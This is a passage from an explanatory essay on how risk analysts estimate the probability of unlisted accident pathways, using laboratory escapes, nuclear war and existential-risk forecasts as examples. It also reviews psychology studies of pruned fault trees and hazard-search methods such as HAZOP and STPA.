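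The estimated rate of nuclear war also depends on the choice of prior. After 80 years without a nuclear war, one common ignorance prior gives an average rate of 1.25% a year and another gives 0.6%. A third, which treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, puts all of its probability on a rate of zero.

Some analysts avoid choosing by using the upper bound itself, which seems cautious. Drug regulators do this for side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make these effects look more common than they are. In a trial with 300 patients, a side effect that never occurred gets a higher estimate (1%) than one that occurred once (0.33%).

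Winkler and colleagues give an example in which a cautious estimate was misleading. A newborn girl was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three upper bound for the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate. An inflated "other" branch can similarly mislead by making the listed pathways look like a small part of the risk and hardly worth fixing. Winkler and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution and choosing a summary only once it's clear what decision it will inform.

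### A count that can't rise

All this assumes that the count could have been something other than zero, which Kaplan and Garrick's definition rules out. An unlisted scenario that occurs goes onto the list, so the "other" category always has a count of zero, no matter how often surprises occur. Bayes' theorem changes a belief about the rate only when the evidence is more likely under some rates than under others. Here the evidence has probability 1 at every rate, so the analyst's prior stays the same, however long the record.

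A hypothetical network of 50 laboratories operates for 20 years, or 1,000 laboratory-years. Every four years, a virus escapes by a pathway that nobody had listed. Each time, the safety officers add the pathway to the list and recalculate the bound on the "other" branch.

| Laboratory-years so far | Escapes by pathways unlisted at the time | Count in "other" after the list is revised | Bound from the rule of three (per year) |
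|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0 | 1.5% |
| 400 | 2 | 0 | 0.75% |
| 600 | 3 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 800 | 4 | 0 | 0.38% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.3% |

The upper bound keeps falling even though surprises continue at a constant rate of 0.5% a year. By the end, the bound is below the rate the officers have experienced.

The remedy is to write down and date the list before the observations begin, then count every later escape by a pathway not on that list as a surprise, even after the pathway becomes known. Counted this way, the record above gives five surprises in 1,000 laboratory-years, or 0.5% a year, with a 90% interval of 0.2% to 1.05%. That rate applies to the original list, however, and the current list has five more entries. For the current list, only observations since the last revision count. If those cover 60 laboratory-years, the bound is 3/60, or 5% a year, instead of 0.3%.

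Kaplan and Garrick could reply that the long record is still informative, and it is for each pathway taken separately. If a pathway missing from the list has not produced an escape in 1,000 laboratory-years, that is evidence that it isn't frequent. But the probability of the "other" branch depends on all the missing pathways together, and the record provides little evidence of how many there are. If there were 1,000 unlisted pathways, each leading to an escape once in 200,000 laboratory-years, nearly all of them would still be unseen after 1,000 laboratory-years. Together they would produce escapes at a rate of 0.5% per laboratory-year, which is the rate in the table.

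The reactor bound therefore requires a dated list of accident pathways, such as the one in WASH-1400, and a judgment that every accident since then followed a listed pathway. The World Nuclear Association counts two major accidents at civil power reactors, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi. If an analyst classified both as unlisted, the bound would rise from 0.00015 to about 0.0003 per reactor-year. As with the Browns Ferry fire, the classification depends on how broad the list's categories are. Chernobyl is harder to classify because the list was written for American reactors and was not meant to cover Soviet designs.

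The nuclear war bound avoids this problem because it counts the top event itself, and nobody would reclassify a nuclear war and reset the count to zero. The count could not, however, include a war that left nobody to do the calculation. The bound also limits only the total risk, and it assumes that the rate has stayed the same since 1945. Hellman's range for a crisis over Cuba is 0.02% to 0.5% a year, so a limit of nearly 4% a year allows an "other" branch at least six times as large as the pathway he modelled.

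### Leak probabilities in Bayesian networks

Builders of Bayesian networks have their own version of the "other" branch. A network needs a probability for each effect under every combination of its causes, and ten yes-or-no causes have 1,024 combinations. The noisy-OR gate reduces this to one number per cause by assuming that each cause, when present, has its own independent chance of producing the effect. In the late 1980s, Max Henrion, then at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended one extra number for "all other causes". Henrion, in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, called it a base rate, and later authors call it the leak probability. With the leak written as λ0, the formula is

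P(effect) = 1 − (1 − λ0) × ∏(1 − λi)^xi

where λi is the chance that cause i produces the effect on its own, and xi is 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The terms after the minus sign give the chance that the leak and every cause present all fail to produce the effect.

In the laboratory example, an exposed worker leads to an escape with probability 25%, and a failed filter does so with probability 10%. Suppose the safety officer sets the leak probability at 1%. In a year when neither event happens, the probability of an escape is 1%. With an exposed worker alone, it is 1 − (0.99 × 0.75), or 25.75%, and with both events it is 33.2%.

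It's easy to count the leak twice. Henrion's network for diagnosing root damage in apple trees used a plant pathologist's estimates. The pathologist put the chance of harmful late-season growth at 10% with no listed cause (the leak), 60% after a warm autumn and 80% after late pruning. The 60% already includes trees that would have grown late anyway, so the warm autumn's own contribution is 1 − 0.4/0.9, or 56%. With this correction, the formula gives 91% for a warm autumn and late pruning together, compared with the pathologist's direct estimate of 90%.

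*Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (Pradhan, Provan and colleagues, 1994) describes a medical network in which all but 74 of the 448 nodes needed a leak. The software lets a user hide some of the diseases, and it moves each hidden disease's contribution into the leaks of the symptoms that disease can cause. If the safety officer hid the exposed-worker pathway, which contributes 1% a year, the leak would rise from 1% to 1.99% and the total would stay the same. When someone discovers a pathway, the same arithmetic works in reverse, and the pathway's probability should come out of the leak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* treats a newly discovered disease in this way, as a hypothesis taken out of the old catch-all.

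Doctors can, at least in principle, measure a leak, because some patients have an enlarged liver but none of the diseases in the network. There are no such cases for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the value of λ0 has to be a judgment. The standard formula also gives the leak the same value under all conditions. Unlisted pathways to nuclear war are presumably more likely to lead to war in a crisis than in calm times, so a constant leak would be too low during a crisis, when it matters most. An analyst could use separate leaks for crises and calm times, but would then have to guess two numbers.

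### Working back from the total

Sometimes it's easier to judge how often a certain kind of system fails than how much a particular model leaves out. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, therefore calculate the probability of the "other" branch by subtraction. They developed the method for NASA, where the top event is usually the loss of a crew.

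They begin with the total risk, PT, before looking at any model of the new system. Launch vehicles, for example, have never done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so a new design is unlikely to have a failure probability below about one in 500. An ordinary fault tree then gives the known risk, PK. If the unknown causes, with probability PU, are independent of the known ones, the formula from the first laboratory example applies. Solving it for PU gives

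PU = (PT − PK) / (1 − PK).

Given a total risk of 2.68% and a known risk of 1.69%, it recovers the 1% for theft.

Everett and Dezfuli justify the independence assumption by arguing that engineers understand the known causes fairly well, so any causes they have missed are probably unrelated to the known ones. This argument is doubtful, because they also say that missing scenarios typically involve organisational problems and complex interactions within the system, and a badly run organisation makes known failures more likely too. But the assumption matters less than one might expect. With a known risk of 0.1 and a total risk of 0.3, the formula gives 0.22 for the unknown causes. The answer would be 0.2 if known and unknown failures never happened together, and 0.3 if every known failure coincided with an unknown one.

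Nobody knows the known risk (PK) or the total risk (PT) exactly, so the paper replaces the single numbers with distributions. In its example, the known risk averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the total averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The paper also assumes that the errors are correlated, so that if the known risk is higher than the model's estimate, the unknown risk is too. This correlation is in the analyst's beliefs about the two probabilities, and the failures themselves can still be independent. A simulation with 10,000 trials put the unknown risk at about 0.23.

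The model's result should also affect the estimate of total risk, because a fault tree that finds a lot of known risk is evidence that the total is high. The size of this effect depends on the completeness factor, which is the known risk divided by the total risk. Everett and Dezfuli also gave this factor an average of 0.3, roughly in line with NASA's guidance for new systems developed under time pressure, such as the Space Shuttle. A known risk of 0.1 and a completeness factor of 0.3 suggest a total of about 0.33, compared with 0.3 from the prior. In the slides for their talk, Everett and Dezfuli combine this evidence with the prior using Bayes' theorem and report an updated total of 0.32. Their 0.23 for the unknown causes used the earlier total. With the updated total, the simple formula gives 0.24.

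A manager who could accept a risk of 0.2 would approve the system based on the fault tree but reject it based on the updated total. Nearly all of the difference comes from two judgments, the prior total and the completeness factor. With a prior total of 0.15 instead of 0.3, the subtraction gives 0.06 for the unknown causes, and with 0.5 it gives 0.44. The update also narrowed the standard deviation of the total from 0.1 to about 0.08, as if the prior and the completeness factor were separate pieces of evidence. If an analyst took both from the history of the Shuttle, the same accidents would count twice. The update also treated the fault tree's result as 100 independent readings of the known risk, which removes most of the uncertainty that the fault tree reported.

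The method therefore needs a good prior for total risk, which has to come from the record of similar systems. Rockets have such a record, but for nuclear war the nearest equivalent is Hellman's figure of about 1% a year. Subtracting his Cuban estimate from that figure would give a number for the "other" branch, but it would be no better supported than the 1%.

Someone can have reason to suspect unknown causes without having any belief about the total risk. A safety officer, for example, may notice that every colleague who reads her list of causes finds something missing, and still have no idea how often laboratories leak. Everett and Dezfuli therefore go too far when they say that the need for a prior is not much of a constraint because someone with no belief about the total risk has no reason to suspect unknown causes.

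Their better argument for including the branch is that leaving it out in effect sets the completeness factor to 1, the most optimistic value possible. By NASA's own figures, the factor for the early Shuttle was far below 1. Including the branch also lets analysts use successful flights as evidence. If unknown causes alone destroyed 23% of flights, the chance of ten successes in a row would be 7%, so ten successes should lower that estimate considerably, even though they would hardly affect the fault tree's estimates of rare component failures. The frozen-list objection doesn't apply, because no pathway, listed or unlisted, led to failure on a successful flight.

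### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science face a similar problem with Bayes' theorem, which divides a total probability of 1 among competing hypotheses and so needs a set that includes every possibility. Scientists never have such a set. In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony gave the name "catchall" to the hypothesis that completes it, which states only that all the others are false, but he declined to give it a numerical probability.

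Statisticians argued about this at a meeting whose discussion was published in 1962, and Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reproduces the exchange. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, said that one can always complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else". George Barnard objected that nobody knows the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Savage conceded that such probabilities are vague, but thought the method workable as long as one can believe in good faith that "something else" is improbable. His ally Dennis Lindley called the probability of "something else" ε, the symbol mathematicians use for very small quantities. Barnard replied that ε might be anything up to 1 and that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance".

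Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, put the objection more strongly. Bayes' theorem requires a likelihood for each hypothesis, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Salmon called the question of the catch-all's likelihood "utterly intractable", because the catch-all contains every theory that nobody has conceived yet, and estimating its likelihood would require predicting the future of science.

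The objection is somewhat weaker for an "other" branch than for a catch-all theory. If unlisted pathways lead to a catastrophe at a rate of λ per year, the chance of no such catastrophe in T years is e^(−λT), whatever the pathways turn out to be, so the branch has a definite likelihood for a frozen-list count. The objection still applies fully to indirect evidence, such as the absence of precursors that reassured some members of the Lewis committee. To quantify that argument, they would have needed the probability of seeing no precursors if such pathways existed. That probability depends on what the pathways are like, because a slow failure with many visible stages leaves traces, while a theft may leave none until it succeeds.

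Salmon's solution was to stop asking how probable a theory is and only compare it with its rivals. Bayes' theorem gives each theory's probability as a fraction, and the catch-all appears only in the denominator, which is the same for all of them. Dividing one theory's probability by another's cancels it:

ratio of probabilities after the evidence = ratio of prior probabilities × ratio of likelihoods.

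Galileo's observation of the full phases of Venus was certain under Copernicus's theory and impossible under Ptolemy's, so it decided between the two without anyone having to consider theories not yet invented. It did not establish that Copernicus was right, because Tycho Brahe's system, in which the other planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, predicted the same phases. Comparisons of catastrophe risks have the same limitation, which Gryphon Scientific accepted when it compared virus strains. An analyst might conclude that false alarms are ten times as dangerous as crises over Cuba without learning how likely a nuclear war is.

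Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, keep the catch-all in the calculation but leave its prior and likelihood as unknown quantities. They also add a rule for growing awareness, which is when someone learns of a possibility she had never considered. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests come back positive, which has a probability of one in 10 billion if the kitchen is careful and about one in 3,000 if it is careless. If she started out undecided, she is now more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that the test strips might be contaminated, in which case five positives were certain.

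Under the rule, the new hypothesis takes its prior probability from the catch-all, and the old hypotheses keep their relative sizes. The careless kitchen is still about three million times as probable as the careful one. But if all three hypotheses start out equal, contaminated strips now account for 99.97% of the probability on the list. Her earlier near-certainty was conditional on a list of two hypotheses, just as a risk estimate that covers only known pathways is conditional on its list of pathways. Wenmackers and Romeijn give an orderly way to revise such an estimate after someone extends the list. But because the catch-all remains an unknown quantity, they can't tell a decision-maker in advance how large the revision is likely to be.

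Another reply avoids the catch-all by testing a claim that many theories share. In Error Statistics, the philosopher Deborah Mayo points out that an experiment which rules out a small value for some physical effect also rules out every theory that predicts a small value, including theories nobody has thought of. Similarly, the 80 years without nuclear war count against any set of pathways, imagined or not, with a combined probability of much more than 4% a year. Such arguments can rule out a large total, but they don't show how to divide the remaining probability between the listed pathways and the "other" branch.

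When someone discovers a new pathway, its probability can be taken from the "other" branch, as in the medical network. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off" and objected that it leaves less and less for later discoveries. In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, Ruhmkorff (2015) suggests that a discovery may instead be a reason to raise the catch-all's probability, because it is further evidence that people overlook plausible theories.

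Both effects occur in risk estimates, and a short calculation can separate them. Suppose the safety officer's prior for the surprise rate is equivalent to a record of one surprise in 1,000 laboratory-years, or 0.1% a year. Over the next 100 laboratory-years, a virus escapes once by an unlisted pathway. A standard Bayesian update combines the two records, giving two surprises in 1,100 laboratory-years, or 0.18% a year. She should then subtract the rate of the newly listed pathway. If it was one of a thousand small ones, the subtraction makes almost no difference and her "other" branch should nearly double, but if it was the only large pathway she had missed, the branch should shrink. She can't tell from a single escape which is the case, so even the direction of the change depends on her prior.

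## Do people give the "other" branch enough probability?

The probability of an "other" branch usually depends on someone's judgment, because there are few or no data to estimate it from. Psychologists have tested this kind of judgment using a car that won't start as the top event.

### The pruned fault tree

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked college students to evaluate a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start (described in Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused. Two more groups did the same with pruned trees, each missing three of the six named branches. The instructions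 warned every group that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

Students who allowed for the missing branches would have moved those delays to "all other problems". For example, the first pruned tree left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The group with the full tree attributed 39 delays in 100 to these branches and another 7.8 to "all other problems", so the group with the pruned tree should have attributed 46.8 to "all other problems", but it attributed only 14.

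The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

| Branch | Students, full tree | Students, first pruned tree | Students, second pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, first pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 | 10.8 | removed |
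| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 | 24.8 | removed |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 | 2.5 | removed |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| *Consistent value for "all other problems"* | | *46.8* | *61.1* | | *44.1* |

Slovic and his co-authors call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. That is a little harsh, because students with the same pruned tree moved only 16% of the delays from the pruned branches to "all other problems", while the mechanics moved 41%. Even so, the mechanics gave "all other problems" less than half the share it should have had. The size of their advantage over the students is also uncertain, since only 29 mechanics took part, 13 with the full tree and 16 with the pruned one.

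"Should" here means consistent with the answers of people who saw the full tree. The researchers did not compare the estimates with repair records, so the experiment can't show which group was more accurate. It shows that people's estimates for "everything else" depend heavily on what the list includes.

The students' estimates had to add up to 100, so the delays missing from "all other problems" went to the remaining branches, and the estimate for the battery rose from 26 to 43. Catastrophe models don't have this constraint. Analysts estimate each listed pathway separately, so if they give the "other" branch too little probability, the total is too low. A second study by the same researchers is consistent with this. People who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason than people who saw the full tree did.

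This matters for Everett and Dezfuli's subtraction method, which needs an estimate of total risk. An expert who has just read an incomplete fault tree may estimate the total too low. Everett and Dezfuli ask for the total before anyone looks at the model, and the car experiment is a good reason to keep that order.

### Availability, ambiguity and credibility

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people give the "other" branch so little probability. The first is availability, the tendency to judge something as likely when examples come easily to mind. A student who doesn't see the word "ignition" may not think of ignition faults or allow for them. The second is ambiguity about where a fault belongs. A loose wire might fit under the battery or under the missing ignition branch, and someone who sees only the battery branch will put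 it there. The third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included the important causes, in which case it is sensible to give "other" a small probability.

To separate availability, ambiguity and credibility as explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was. They also observed separately which causes people came up with and how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and any ambiguity that a tree's designers couldn't remove added to it. Credibility explained none of the effect, although participants had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like.

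The result for credibility is bad news for risk analysts, because if people had given "other" too little probability out of trust in whoever drew the tree, a warning about omissions might have corrected this. Availability is harder to deal with, because the analyst listing the pathways has the same trouble as the reader in thinking of what is missing. Slovic and colleagues cite an older study in which people living on flood plains tended to treat the largest recent flood as the largest they needed to worry about.

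Ambiguity about categories matters less in a catastrophe model. An analyst might count a hacker's fake missile warning as a "technical glitch", although it fits that category poorly. This makes the "other" branch smaller and the glitch branch larger, but it doesn't change the total probability.

### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler fitted such results into a general account of how people judge probability. According to Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, different descriptions of the same event can lead to different judgments. Each description has a degree of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

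P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s stands for support. Unpacking a description means replacing it with a list of the cases it covers, and this usually increases its support. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" therefore seems more likely than "death from an accident", although the two are the same event.

Suppose a virus has escaped from a laboratory and the safety officer is judging how it got out. Her three listed pathways have a combined support of 9 and "some other pathway" has a support of 1, so she gives "some other pathway" a probability of 10%. A colleague then unpacks "some other pathway" into a theft, a flood, a leaking drain and anything else. If its support rises to 3, her estimate rises to 3/12, or 25%. Suppose the colleague had instead unpacked the listed pathways, for example by splitting "infected worker" into needle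 injuries, animal bites and torn gloves. If their combined support had risen to 18, her estimate for "some other pathway" would have fallen to 1/19, or about 5%.

Analysts mostly do the second kind of unpacking. They may spend months dividing the listed pathways into finer steps while "other" remains a single line. According to support theory, this makes "other" seem less likely even if it uncovers no new pathway. Some of the reduction may be justified, since a team that has studied a system closely has probably missed less. But an analyst can't tell how much of the reduction comes from better knowledge and how much from the longer list.

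Experts in other fields make similar judgments. Physicians who read short descriptions of patients tended to discount diagnoses that the researchers hadn't named.

The theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 1, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 1 in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. So when an expert estimates the probability that the next escape will follow a listed pathway, an analyst can't assume that the expert would give the remaining probability to unlisted pathways if asked about them directly.

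### Remedies

The simplest remedy, telling people that the list is incomplete and giving them an "other" branch, was not enough in the car experiment. Every group had both and still gave the branch far too little probability. Experience seems to have helped the mechanics somewhat. Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities may also help, since Tversky and Koehler report that the inconsistency is weaker for frequencies. But it can't be a full solution, because the car experiment already asked for a number of delays out of 100. Clearer categories would reduce the part of the error due to ambiguity but not the part due to availability.

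Unpacking the "other" branch has a stronger effect. In one experiment, 32 men with experience in planning searches estimated where a fictional missing person might be. The "other" branch was the possibility that the person had left the search area. Those who first considered five ways this could have happened gave it a higher probability than those who first considered scenarios within the area. This difference could affect whether a team keeps searching the same area.

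It is hard to know when to stop adding pathways to the list. Someone who gives every pathway she is shown at least 0.1% a year will give 40 far-fetched ones a total of almost 4% a year or more, and a longer list would raise the total further. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Their example is recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, when scientists raised hypothetical dangers, speculation grew, and leading researchers soon regretted having mentioned the subject.

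Unpacking also can't supply a pathway that nobody has thought of, though it can remind the safety officer of drains she had forgotten. And since none of these experiments compared the judgments with a known answer, we can't tell from them when an "other" branch enlarged by unpacking is large enough.

### Explicit residuals in estimates of existential risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. He defined this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or through a collapse or dystopia from which humanity never recovers. His estimate for "unforeseen" human-caused risks was about one in 30, roughly 33 times his estimates for nuclear war and climate change, which were each about one in 1,000. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*,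 was surprised by how high the "unforeseen" estimate was compared with Ord's others.

Ord has a separate entry called "other" human-caused risks, at about one in 50. It covers five named things: dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Only the "unforeseen" entry stands for pathways that nobody has listed, so only that entry is an "other" branch in the sense used here.

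Ord puts the total risk at one in six. *Critical Review of The Precipice* attributes about ten percentage points of this to AI, three to engineered pandemics, and most of the rest to the "unforeseen" and "other" entries. The unforeseen risks alone make up about a fifth of the total, so Ord's completeness factor is a little over 0.8.

He writes that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 1% to 10% for the unforeseen risks. MichaelA found this surprisingly precise and pointed out that the evidence and models are much better for some risks, such as asteroid impacts, than for others. A single factor of three for all of them is hard to justify, because if it is right for asteroids, it is surely too small for unforeseen risks.

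The historical record can't support a figure as high as one in 30. If *Homo sapiens* has survived for 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% per century for extinction from natural causes, whether or not anyone has thought of them. (As with nuclear war, nobody would be around to record a failure.) Ord uses a similar argument to conclude that the natural risk is very low. His figure for unforeseen human-caused risks is over 20 times that bound, so it must rest on a belief that technology has changed the situation. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* argues that because new risks have appeared as technology has advanced, there may be worse ones that nobody has discovered. This is a reason to expect new pathways, but it doesn't give a rate for them. The paper's author finds the argument compelling but is no more than 50% confident that it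 is correct.

Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, gave their residual a much lower probability, 0.1%. They called it "unknown consequences" and counted it as one of the 12 risks. Their report for the Global Challenges Foundation covers risks with what they call infinite impact, meaning that all human life ends or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. Their examples of unknown consequences, as Vice reported, include a video game so addictive that people die playing it, animals that scientists make more intelligent than humans, and hostile aliens. They argued that such risks may look absurd individually but could add up to a meaningful share of the total, and that people in the past would have found many of today's risks ridiculous.

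Pamlin and Armstrong called their probabilities "placeholder estimates", to be improved later with methods such as fault trees and expert elicitation. These methods would help least with the residual, since a fault tree has to be built from known causes.

Their main list also deliberately omits threats that nobody can do anything about, such as a nearby gamma-ray burst, because they wanted to promote useful action. Their 12 categories together therefore don't cover every way civilisation could end. To compile the list, they searched the academic literature and the priorities of leading organisations, then held two workshops with outside experts, who added one category, global system collapse.

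### A residual implied by subtraction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants about total risk, but not directly about unlisted pathways. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 80 experts. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median estimates for catastrophe and extinction by 2100. Catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive.

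| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Causes not due to humans, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| *Sum of the named causes* | *7.98%* | *0.47%* |
| Total, from a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |
| *Difference* | *1.07 points* | *0.53 points* |

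If the last row is read as the forecasters' "other" branch, the completeness factor would be 0.88 for a catastrophe but only 0.47 for extinction. A lower factor for extinction is at least plausible because, as the review *Extinction of the human species* points out, anything capable of causing it has been either very improbable historically or entirely unprecedented.

But the median total can differ from the sum of the medians for each cause, even when no forecaster gives any probability to "other". Suppose three forecasters consider three causes and believe that nothing else could cause the catastrophe. Each gives 3% to a different cause and zero to the other two. The median for every cause is zero, but the median total is 3%, which leaves a gap of three points. The gap can also be negative. If each forecaster instead gives zero to a different cause and 2% to the other two, the medians add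 up to 6%, while the median total is 4%.

The superforecasters disagreed a great deal. Their median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.38% overall, but 0.225% among those who answered a survey after the tournament and 0.088% among the 20% who were best at predicting other participants' answers. Using 0.225% instead of 0.38% would widen the extinction gap from 0.53 to about 0.69 percentage points, even if no one changed their estimate. The pathogen estimates came from the later survey, so the sum already combines answers from different groups.

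The named causes also leave out climate change and nanotechnology, so even a real gap would include pathways that people have been discussing for decades. To measure the residual properly, the institute would have to subtract each forecaster's probabilities for the named causes from that forecaster's total before taking the median.

### Comparing the residuals

| Estimate | Outcome | Residual | Share of total |
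|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, "unforeseen" human-caused risks | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 3.3% | About 20% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, "unknown consequences" | Infinite impact within 100 years | 0.1% | No total given |
| Tournament, implied by medians | Extinction by 2100 | 0.53 points | 53% |
| Tournament, implied by medians | Catastrophe by 2100 | 1.07 points | 12% |

Ord's residual is about 33 times Pamlin and Armstrong's, although the outcomes are similar and the period is the same. Pamlin and Armstrong's residual includes aliens, which Ord puts in a separate "other" entry. A fair comparison would add part of that entry to his 3.3%, which would make the difference larger. The ranking also depends on the measure. Ord's residual is about six times the tournament's for extinction, but it makes up a much smaller share of total risk.

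Neither Ord nor Pamlin and Armstrong had a count of surprises to work from, and no new evidence explains the change from 0.1% in 2015 to 3.3% in 2020. Ord and the superforecasters are fairly close on natural causes, for which there is a long record. He gives 0.01% and they give 0.0043%, for slightly different outcomes and periods. But the size of the gap between estimates doesn't by itself prove whether they are measurements or guesses. Ord and the superforecasters are even closer on nuclear war, at 0.1% and 0.074%, without any comparable record, and they differ about 26-fold on AI. People who disagree about AI can at least go through the steps of a pathway to find where they disagree, which they can't do for a pathway nobody has listed.

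A good forecasting record doesn't settle whose probability for the "other" branch is better either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters and experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds them about equally accurate. Those questions were about near-term events that somebody had thought to ask about.

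The car experiment is a weak basis for correcting published residuals. Its participants gave "all other problems" between a third and a half of the consistent value, so the same correction would double or triple Ord's residual, from 3.3% to between 7% and 10%. But the students had forgotten about ignition systems, and anyone could have reminded them. Nobody can show Ord the full tree, and he was thinking specifically about what his list might lack when he made his estimate.

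## Can a deliberate search find the missing pathways?

Analysts can look for missing pathways before they decide how much probability to give the "other" branch. Engineers have several methods for this, most of which give a team prompts so that its list doesn't depend only on what comes to mind.

### Prompts for finding pathways

A master logic diagram starts from the top event and works backwards. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes it as similar in form to a fault tree. For a virus leaving a laboratory, the first level might list what can cross the walls: air, water, solid waste, people, animals and objects. Analysts then ask how each could carry the virus out. Gaps are more likely at the lower levels than at the first, as in the nuclear war model with 14 scenarios.

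A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts with small departures from normal operation and works forwards. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2025), the method dates from 1963, when three people from the British company ICI met regularly for several months to examine the design of a phenol plant. A HAZOP team divides a drawing of the plant into sections and states what each section is meant to do. It then applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to that intention, and asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. The work is slow and tiring. Pasman and Rogers's *HAZOP* recommends half-day sessions because a team that has worked all morning achieves much less in the afternoon.

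Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts draw a control structure showing who or what gives orders to whom, from valves and operators up to managers and regulators, and what information comes back. For every order, they ask whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, give it at all, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. They then ask what could cause each dangerous case. This can reveal accidents in which every component works correctly but they interact badly.

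A red team works from a goal instead of a set of prompts. Its members try to defeat the system by any means they can think of, as an attacker would. This method suits threats such as bioterrorism, where people choose the pathway.

### One drain, two searches

Suppose the invented laboratory treats its wastewater twice, as the site at Pirbright did, and a drain connects the two treatments. A HAZOP team might state the intention as "all the water from the first treatment reaches the second, and nothing else enters the drain".

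| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No water arrives | Blocked pipe | Water backs up into the building |
| More | More water than the drain can carry | Rain gets in through manholes | Water overflows onto the ground |
| Less | Less water arrives than was sent | Cracked pipe | Contaminated water soaks into the soil |
| Reverse | Water flows backwards | Failed pump | Contaminated water reaches a clean area |
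| Part of | The first treatment is only partly effective | Too little disinfectant | More live virus enters the drain |
| As well as | Mud enters along with the water | Damaged manhole | The second treatment works less well |
| Other than | The water goes somewhere else | A builder connects the wrong pipes | Water leaves the site after one treatment |

The consultancy Primatech warns that a team picking deviations by rote from a standard set will probably miss important ones. Here, "less" leads to the cracked pipe and "more" to the heavy rain, both of which probably played a part at Pirbright. Because the construction vehicles that carried mud past a farm don't appear on a drawing of the pipes, neither word leads to them unless the team keeps following the water after it has left the drain.

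STPA would start with the people who control the drain and the orders they give. A site manager might fail to order a pipe repair because two organisations share the site and each expects the other to pay. An order to start the building work is dangerous if it sends vehicles across wet ground above a leak. When the analysts ask why a manager would allow this, they may notice that nobody compares how much water enters the drain with how much leaves it, so the manager has no way of knowing about the leak.

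The STPA team finds the unpaid repair and the vehicles more easily, while the HAZOP team is more likely to notice the wrongly connected pipe. Both searches are easy to write now that we know what happened at Pirbright, so the example can't show whether a team working in 2006 would have found the leak.

### Checking the lists against real incidents

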